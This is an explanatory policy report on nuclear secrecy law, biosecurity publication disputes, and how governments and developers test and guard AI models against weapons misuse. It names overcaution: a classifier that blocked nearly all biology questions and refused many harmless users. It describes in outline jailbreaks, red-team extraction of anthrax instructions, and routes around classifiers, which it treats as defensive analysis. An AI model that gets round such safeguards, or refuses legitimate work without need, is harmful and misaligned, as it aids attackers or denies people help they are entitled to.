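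On 26 March the judge offered the two sides mediation by a panel of five people with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. They did not reach an agreement, and he issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication until a full trial. When the magazine later asked him to lift it, he responded with a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

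Others soon published the supposed secret. In a letter to a senator, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory identified published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that too. The government abandoned the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October. The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

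The case never went to trial, and Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise, or to treat a new combination of public facts as a secret. No court decided whether publishing the article was a crime. In a settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone. Warren released about 95% of the sealed court papers but refused to withdraw his orders. The defendants paid their own legal costs of about $250,000.

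### When an AI model combines public facts

*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, considers what the Atomic Energy Act would mean for a chatbot that is trained only on public text but gives a correct, unpublished explanation of some part of a nuclear weapon. The explanation would fall within the definition of Restricted Data even though nobody had leaked a document.

On a literal reading, the user now holds a secret, and so does the company if it has stored the conversation. The model's status is less clear. Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, suggest that a model with openly published weights might itself be born secret if users can extract the information from it. With a closed model, only the answers might be secret, because the company can filter them. This distinction is doubtful, because a filter limits who can extract the information but does not remove it from the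 weights. The regulations define classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a closed model might fit that definition as well as an open one does. But the practical consequences are much worse with an open model, because nobody can recall the copies.

The relevant offence requires a person to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data in that way. A user who knowingly passes the answer to a foreign weapons programme has probably committed it. Holding the information is not enough, so a curious user who tells nobody probably has not.

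The developer's position is harder to judge. Zhang and Henderson think the developer would face a high chance of liability even if the model drew only on public sources. They note that Warren inferred The Progressive's "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the information itself, and that AI developers have publicly warned about the nuclear risks of their models.

That probably overstates what the case can support. Officials told The Progressive before publication that its article contained Restricted Data and explained why they thought it would do harm. A developer may never learn that its model gave a particular answer, or that the answer was correct and secret. Giving general warnings about future models is not the same as knowing this. If the Department of Energy told the developer about the problem and the developer kept offering the model unchanged, it would be in much the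 same position as the magazine. The government could then seek an injunction before any crime occurred, because the Act allows injunctions against people who are about to violate it.

It is also unclear how far a developer may test for the problem. Useful testing means trying to produce answers that the company has no authority to hold, and the regulations apply to anyone who generates potential Restricted Data. Without clearances, its staff also cannot check the answers. The company can send written questions to the department, which aims to reply within 60 days and promises not to punish anyone for asking. But officials may be unable to confirm whether an answer is correct without revealing a secret. The Progressive's experience is also discouraging, because the magazine asked for a technical check and the government sued it nine days later.

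The largest companies let officials do the testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude since that April. The work involved a top secret environment, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Anthropic later worked with the NNSA to develop a classifier for nuclear conversations.

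These arrangements do little to help small developers without government contacts. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear-secrecy questions and a process that any developer can use. They also doubt that controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controls on fissile material would still work in that case.

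### Why biology has no equivalent

In the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned in its brief that another technology, such as recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources), might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Congress has never created a biological version of Restricted Data.

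The government explored extending the nuclear approach to cryptography. According to the House report, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, wanted a system like the Atomic Energy Act's but thought it would work best if it were voluntary. By late 1980 a group of academics and officials was considering a plan for authors to submit sensitive papers to the agency before publication. A committee of five people with security clearances would advise on disputes. The plan took into account that cryptography, like biology, had many civilian uses and many researchers outside government.

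In 1985, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) set the general policy for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive keeps such research open as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded results, the government is to classify them. Otherwise, it may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute provides for it. Fundamental research is therefore generally either open to everyone or classified, with no intermediate category for approved scientists.

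A dispute over H5N1 bird flu showed the difficulty with this policy. The virus was often deadly in the people it infected but did not spread easily between them. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, both with US funding, separately produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics feared that detailed accounts of the work would help someone start a pandemic.

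Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The US government proposed giving the full papers to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. The board could not enforce its recommendation, but the journals postponed publication while officials looked for a way to provide this access.

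No system for sharing the full H5N1 papers with selected readers was ready in time. Nobody had agreed who would keep the papers, who would choose the readers, or what would happen if a reader in another country passed them on. Because the work was unclassified, US freedom of information law might have forced officials to release the missing details. Withholding those details could also have made them subject to export controls, since the exemption for published research would no longer clearly apply. Countries affected by H5N1 had also supplied virus samples and had a strong claim to the results. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, influenza experts and officials concluded that partial publication was not practical and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

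In March, after reviewing revised manuscripts, the advisory board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. The board's members now had more evidence of the papers' public-health value, and there was still no workable system for sharing the full versions with only some readers, so their change of mind did not show that the details were harmless.

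The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to Science, because European rules on dual-use goods also covered the technology described in it. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His institution challenged the requirement, arguing that the rules exempted basic scientific research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the exemption applied. The case shows that a state can require a licence for an individual scientific paper without classifying it, although the licence does not control who reads the paper after publication.

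A US policy on risky biological research, issued in March 2012, kept the same basic choice. If researchers could not reduce the risks in other ways, funding agencies could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. Vetted access to AI models is the kind of intermediate option that officials could not create, and it needs no special legal category because a company can choose its own users. It does not restrict access to the published H5N1 papers, which are still available to anyone.

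### AI models on classified networks

Governments are also running AI models on classified networks. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network. The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and developing protections against biological threats.

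The risk depends on whether the model only reads classified documents or is also trained on them. When a model reads a document to answer a question, the text enters its temporary working memory and its weights don't change. The conversation may be secret, but the laboratory can delete it or store it securely. Training changes the weights, and a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a model trained on secrets may itself be classified. Its owner may have to keep it on approved computers, and the company that supplied the original model could not simply take the new version back.

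Training also conflicts with need-to-know restrictions. In a filing system, officials can give an engineer access to one project and not another. Training mixes material from both projects in the same weights, and there is no reliable way to block one project's material for a particular user. Instructing the model to withhold it is also unreliable, because models do not always follow such instructions. The cautious solution is to limit access to people entitled to see all the training material, or to train separate models for separate groups.

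The weapons laboratories still see good reasons to train their own models. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because they were not trained on the specialised data. The three laboratories have built a prototype through federated learning, in which each trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. Software averages the weights and returns the combined model to the laboratories for another round of training. The weights can carry traces of the data, so federated learning does not remove the need-to-know problem. The laboratories needed a formal agreement before they could exchange weights. An NNSA official said the agency would need to keep training and retraining models on its classified data.

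The Pentagon has a similar proposal to train military versions of commercial models in approved data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review in March 2026. The Pentagon would own the data and planned to test the models on unclassified data first. Company staff would see the classified data only in rare cases and with clearance. In May, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to put advanced AI on classified networks. Those agreements concern the use of AI on the networks and do not show that the training plan has gone ahead.

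On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that it will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and production sites, and host its first work for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI science programme. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency's head, Brandon Williams, told a conference that the government could no longer set the pace in AI and had to keep up with industry. A shared system makes collaboration easier, but a mistake in its access rules could expose information from more sites.

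A safer design keeps the secrets in a document store rather than in the model's weights. When an engineer asks a question, the search software checks that person's clearance and approved projects, then gives the model only documents the engineer could have opened directly. The model answers from those documents. This works only if the permissions are accurate and the system doesn't carry information from one user's session into another's.

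Even then, the model can create a secret by combining documents that the engineer is allowed to read. Under US rules, a collection of facts may need more protection than any of them separately, and the government made a similar argument against The Progressive. Checking permissions document by document cannot detect such a secret, so someone trained in classification may still have to review the answer before the engineer shares it.

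## Why testing AI models needs specialists and official bodies

A developer that tests its model for dangerous knowledge can easily see whether the model refuses a question. Judging an answer is harder. The case for official testing in the nuclear field is short:

1. Judging whether a technical answer is dangerous takes someone who knows the correct answer.
2. Secrecy law stops the people who know the correct answers about nuclear weapons from sharing them with a company.
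3. A developer therefore cannot test its model for nuclear risk alone.

Testers need expert knowledge because models make mistakes that sound right, as they did with the novices in the Boston trial. An unqualified tester who believed such a mistake would report a dangerous ability that the model lacks. They might also dismiss a brief, dull answer that solved a weapon-maker's problem.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a demonstration at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Four of the institute's experts overcame a chatbot's safeguards and obtained instructions for making anthrax. Computing skill was enough to show that the safeguards could fail, but judging whether the instructions would have worked takes a microbiologist.

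Official testing is useful partly because it lets a developer refuse fewer questions. A developer could avoid the problem by refusing every advanced question about nuclear physics, but that would also deny answers to reactor engineers and students.

### Chemistry and biology

The argument is much weaker for biology, because no law makes biological knowledge secret from the start. A university virologist can write a hard question, grade the model's answer and explain the grade to the company. Private organisations now do much of this work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tripled during 2025, adding to its expertise in virology, software engineering and policy. The team wants its tests to measure whether a model expands someone's ability to do harm, which is harder than measuring how much biology the model knows.

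Developers already depend on such groups. *SecureBio*, an online digest of SecureBio's part in testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that the organisation helped to develop. They include long virology tasks, written with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science, and a test of whether a model could defeat DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

Governments have knowledge that private biologists lack, such as intelligence about would-be attackers and records of past weapons programmes. That information helps testers choose realistic scenarios, though they can usually grade a model's biology answers without it.

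Chemistry falls somewhere between the two. Scientists have published much of the chemistry of known agents, but few people outside government laboratories have worked with them. A company can legally consult chemists but may struggle to find enough with the right experience.

The shortage of specialists affects the evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's finding that the model had not reached CB-2 relied heavily on expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and grade the help they get. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and agreed with the finding, but pointed out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With three graders, one unusually strict or lenient person can change the result. The experts also know what to ask, so their sessions may not show what a less capable attacker would get.

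MCNAIR also suspected that the test on RNA sequences understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a specialised processor and up to a million tokens, the units in which models read and write text. MCNAIR estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, because a million tokens cost $50 and a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour.

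Models often improve on hard tasks when they get a larger allowance, and Anthropic had not shown whether this one would. That is a better objection than unequal spending, since a dollar buys very different things from a model and a person. MCNAIR asked the company to raise the allowance, publish scores at several allowance levels or justify the limit. Publishing the scores would answer the objection most directly and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

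### How the NNSA tested Claude

The best-documented case of official testing of an AI model for nuclear risks began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started about a year of red-teaming Claude with Anthropic. NNSA staff worked in a top-secret cloud, where they could use their knowledge of weapons to probe Claude and assess its answers without exposing secrets on an ordinary commercial system.

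NNSA staff then used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

This step worked around the secrecy problem because a classifier only has to detect where a conversation is heading, which doesn't require the correct answers. A librarian can similarly notice that someone is requesting every book on poisons without knowing how to make a poison. But the list can only contain what officials were willing to share, so if the most revealing warning sign was too secret to write down, the classifier could not learn it from the list.

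The classifier was also difficult to check, because the NNSA could not give Anthropic classified examples and Anthropic did not want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose officials checked the labels. Anthropic then used their comments to refine the classifier and repeated the process.

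An official reveals much less by confirming a label than by explaining it. Arms inspectors apply a similar principle when they use information barriers, which let them confirm a fact about a warhead without seeing its design.

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced the results of this preliminary testing. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

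### What the test figures can support

These three figures reveal the mix of prompts. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted, and its errors made up 3.8% of the whole test. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then

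0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, roughly 219 were harmful and only about 81 were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81, as happened here. The detection rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was too small to support that conclusion.

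False alarms matter more in practice than they did in the test because most real users are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be genuine. A false-positive rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false alarms. The proportion of harmful conversations is invented, but the problem arises whenever harmful use is rare. Accuracy on a test in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on real traffic.

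These calculations also assume that the artificial prompts resembled real ones. The final figures would be too favourable as well if they came from prompts that Anthropic had already used to refine the classifier, because the classifier would have been adjusted to fit those prompts.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had deployed the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms if a flag leads to a review, but it would help less if each flag immediately blocked the user.

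The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were entering deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that it was running. This is encouraging, but such prompts are probably easier to recognise than those of an attacker posing as a student.

Nobody has published a detection rate for real conversations, and one would be hard to measure. The officials who best understand weapons work checked artificial prompts, and the company with access to real conversations lacks their knowledge. A missed conversation looks like any other, so someone would have to search the unflagged traffic to find it.

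### Whether a chatbot matters to nuclear proliferation

Some sceptics think the classifier guards against something a chatbot could not do anyway. Gault (2025) asked in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* whether the classifier would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

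Her objection is right about the results of secret tests. A chatbot cannot repeat results it was never given, which is partly why the weapons laboratories want to train their own models.

Much of the sensitive knowledge in this field can be worked out from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had also used only public sources. A model trained on the same literature might combine facts in the same way, so a classifier can still be useful even if the training data contains no secrets.

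The stronger reason for doubt is the need for fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. A state that wanted help producing it could run an open model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier would not screen the conversation. The classifier is probably most useful against individuals or small groups, who are the least likely to obtain the material.

The classifier may still be worth having, because sending conversations for review places little burden on ordinary users, and a flagged conversation could be an early sign that someone is trying to build a weapon. Catching such signs is a more modest purpose than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Because the results of the classified tests are secret, the public cannot tell whether officials found a specific reason to worry about Claude or built the classifier as a precaution.

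### The British and American testing institutes

The NNSA covers one field. Two government institutes test advanced models for a wider range of risks, and both depend on developers to cooperate.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had £360 million in government funding and about 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its red team attacks a model's safeguards and reports weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. According to The Star, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and has got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

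The institute can show that a particular version of a model has a weakness, but it has no regulatory power, so it cannot order the developer to fix the weakness or delay a release. It does not receive information about how companies train their leading models. It keeps much of its research private, sharing it with certain government agencies and companies.

The institute's access has become less certain. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar US bodies had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House then asked both companies not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities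 had tested them. The institute has not lost all access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. But because it depends on companies for access, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and now with the US government too.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow specialists from several agencies to test models in classified settings. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought the total to five major developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release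 access to AI models*.

This is close to what advocates of official testing want, since cleared specialists can examine an unrestricted model where they may discuss secrets, but the arrangement is politically vulnerable. In June White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, though internal testing continued. The White House had already forced out a new head of the centre, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting in April. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader, had not resumed publication and had staff reporting to the White House.

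The centre is also small, with about $10 million for 2026. The British institute's £360 million may not be directly comparable, because it appears to be a total commitment, while the American figure covers a single year.

### Reviewers who see the unpublished evidence

An outside expert can also check a company's work by reading the evidence that it keeps from the public. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the dangers from its models were low. The report had separate chapters on known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and the chapter on known weapons covered evidence about ways around Anthropic's safeguards. A company has good reason to withhold some of that evidence, but readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage hides a dangerous detail or a weak argument.

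SecureBio reviewed the unredacted version of the chemical and biological section and describes its review, by Andrew Liu, as the first of its kind. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists the review. A biosecurity specialist who reads the full text can judge whether the redacted evidence supports the public conclusion, and can report that judgment without revealing the evidence. No government has to take part, because the material is a company secret that the company may show to anyone it chooses. However, a reviewer would need a clearance to read an unredacted report containing Restricted Data.

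METR's review of a different section of the same report shows that such a reviewer can publicly disagree with the developer. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also wrote an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both, explained how they differed and advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Publishing the original criticism is much better evidence of METR's independence than a favourable review would have been.

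Even a reviewer with the full document sees only what the company knew and chose to include. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not run its blocking biological classifiers on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Anthropic searched the exchanges afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low" and said other unknown gaps were now more likely.

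No one could have found that gap by reading the February text alone, even unredacted. Finding it would have taken an auditor who could question staff, inspect the systems and compare the company's description with what its software was doing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, has the authority to request an outside review of the reports. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he would at minimum request one next time.

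MCNAIR made a similar complaint about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to assess for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. MCNAIR called this highly concerning and wanted reviews like SecureBio's for every major release. US officials may have tested the model for these risks, since ITPro reports that US bodies had access. But CAISI no longer publishes, so people outside the government cannot know whether such tests took place or be reassured by them.

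Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to use external evaluators. Its June 2026 draft prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen these risks. It does not list chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the proposal would do least for the field that is hardest for a company to test alone.

### Trusting results that nobody may publish

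When evidence is secret, the public has to rely on the people who have seen it, and their incentives vary. A developer wants to release its model, and an agency that helped build a safeguard has some interest in finding that it works. The NNSA had this interest when it checked the labels of a classifier based on its own list, because it was a partner in the project and not an independent examiner. Its check is still worth much more than Anthropic's word alone, because the agency knows the subject and would suffer badly if a failure came to light.

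A recent US order goes further in combining these roles. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Mingyan Liu, examines Executive Order 14409, signed in June, which sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret standard and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that no outsider can catch errors. The order does not cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but a secret standard for those would have the same weakness.

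Outsiders may not learn much about how the tests work either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the White House had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom of information lawsuit. Officials can reasonably withhold test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. They seem to have less reason to hide who runs the tests, which models they have tested or what happens when a model does badly.

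Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models. These centres run secure facilities, are allowed to do little outside work, and would not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. For nuclear risk, there are fewer assessors to choose from, because the three weapons laboratories are themselves such centres and Anthropic built its classifier with help from the Department of Energy's laboratories.

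A laboratory that took no part in the project could write its own prompts, keep them secret from both Anthropic and the NNSA team, and publish the number of prompts and the error rates. If it tested 1,000 benign prompts and got no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would fall from nearly 4% to about 0.3%. CAISI has also begun work with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards. If that succeeds, officials might eventually check a classifier on real conversations without reading them.

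## How AI safeguards withhold sensitive information from the public

When someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory, the developer wants to keep the answer from attackers without turning away people with ordinary reasons to ask. Developers usually rely on several safeguards in sequence to do this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes one such system, the stricter protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.

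Anthropic based its safeguards on the assumption that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore worries most about a "universal jailbreak", a method of prompting that gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. A trick that works on only one question, or that produces vague answers, would not be enough for such a long project. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker if a short exchange is enough, for instance if an attacker gets a good plan in one sitting and carries it out alone.

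### Refusals learned in training

As a first safeguard, developers train a model to decline harmful requests or answer them only in general terms. If asked about the virus, the model might explain how a weakened virus can serve as a vaccine but leave out the laboratory procedure. OpenAI has trained its models to give these partial answers, which it calls safe completions, since GPT-5.

The model processes the whole conversation, so its answer can depend on earlier questions and the user's stated purpose. But it cannot verify that purpose, and clever prompting can bypass the refusals it learned in training. In 2025 Anthropic noted that widely known universal jailbreaks worked on most models without further protection, so it added classifiers to its more capable models. In February 2026 it still kept weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, under lighter protections built around refusal training,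 because it thought those models could give an attacker little help even if they never refused.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

Classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer in real time. Checking the answer can reveal a harmful request that was disguised to look harmless. If a classifier detects a forbidden subject, it blocks the exchange or, with Claude Fable 5, sends the request to the less capable Opus 5.

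Running a second large model on every conversation takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a more efficient system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The system also uses linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that work on the model's internal activity instead of its text. Together with other changes, these methods cut computation to a fortieth of what the baseline classifier needed.

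The best early evidence that classifiers can resist determined attempts to bypass them comes from a public challenge. Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33.

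Anthropic also scored the successful answers for detail, compared them with answers from a model without safeguards, and concluded that jailbreaks often make a model less useful. The model without safeguards scored higher on seven of the eight questions and slightly lower on the other, 4.4 against 4.8. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, so someone who kept trying might have got more.

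Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than those used in the challenge and set a lower target for false alarms. Either change could have made the classifiers easier to defeat, but automated tests suggest that neither did. The deployed system blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded against an early version, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts. It also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions, but all of the disguises were already known, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the system would block new ones.

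The later system also did well against human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. Testers still find ways past such filters.

An attacker might also ask only innocent-looking questions and combine the answers themselves. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to limit this, but its published tests mostly measure resistance to disguised versions of plainly harmful questions. Coverage also depends on what the developer chose to block. The 2025 classifiers blocked 72.3% of questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% in another common set of hazard questions. Anthropic had not aimed for 100%, because the most dangerous material had been deliberately left out of both tests.

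### Finding misuse afterwards

Once an answer has got past the safeguards, a developer can only limit what the user does next. Anthropic's 2025 plan included running more powerful classifiers over past conversations. Such classifiers can be more thorough than real-time ones because no user is waiting for a reply. By February 2026 Anthropic had made this a lower priority, saying the results had not been actionable enough.

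The company relies more heavily on outsiders to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. Contractors also search online forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a model to write many variations, then retrain the classifier on them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on the first half of the prompts cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although testing and deployment could add days.

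Anthropic said in February 2026 that jailbreaks it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the latest. The delay matters because of the 2025 report's forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. For a three-month weapon project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of detailed help. The record up to February was better than the forecast, since Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak in the nine months after the classifiers' launch. Its contractors had found none in private circles either, but the company could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

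Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in biology. The company shared its findings with the authorities where appropriate. WDBO reports that unnamed users had tried to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful. These cases are evidence that some people try to misuse AI in this way, but they do not show how many others went unnoticed.

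The usual penalty is to ban the account, but a banned user keeps the answers already received and can try to open another account or go to another company. Review also requires records, and The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off Anthropic's classifiers for contractors also turned off logging.

Protecting the weights is a separate job for security staff, who monitor computers and networks and do not need to know what users ask. Anthropic believes most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, but it does not make this claim about sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. This exception is serious because a state is more likely than a lone attacker to have the computers needed to run a large model.

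### One question from three people

A curious student might ask how to grow a virus. A vaccine researcher might ask because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. An attacker could use the same words. If 1,000 people send identical questions and one of them is an attacker, the developer must either wrongly refuse 999 people or help the attacker. Improving the classifier does not change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker.

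Asking users to explain themselves helps a little because a careless attacker may give something away, but a careful one can lie. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Ordinary research can also look dangerous, as when scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

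Anthropic first blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5. It knew that most of the people it blocked would be harmless, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. The company announced on 7 August 2026 that the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its own testing.

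An 85% reduction leaves about one in seven of the earlier fallbacks. Anthropic did not say how many of those were harmless requests, or how many harmful ones the new classifier missed. It expected the change to help mainly students, people with everyday health questions, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

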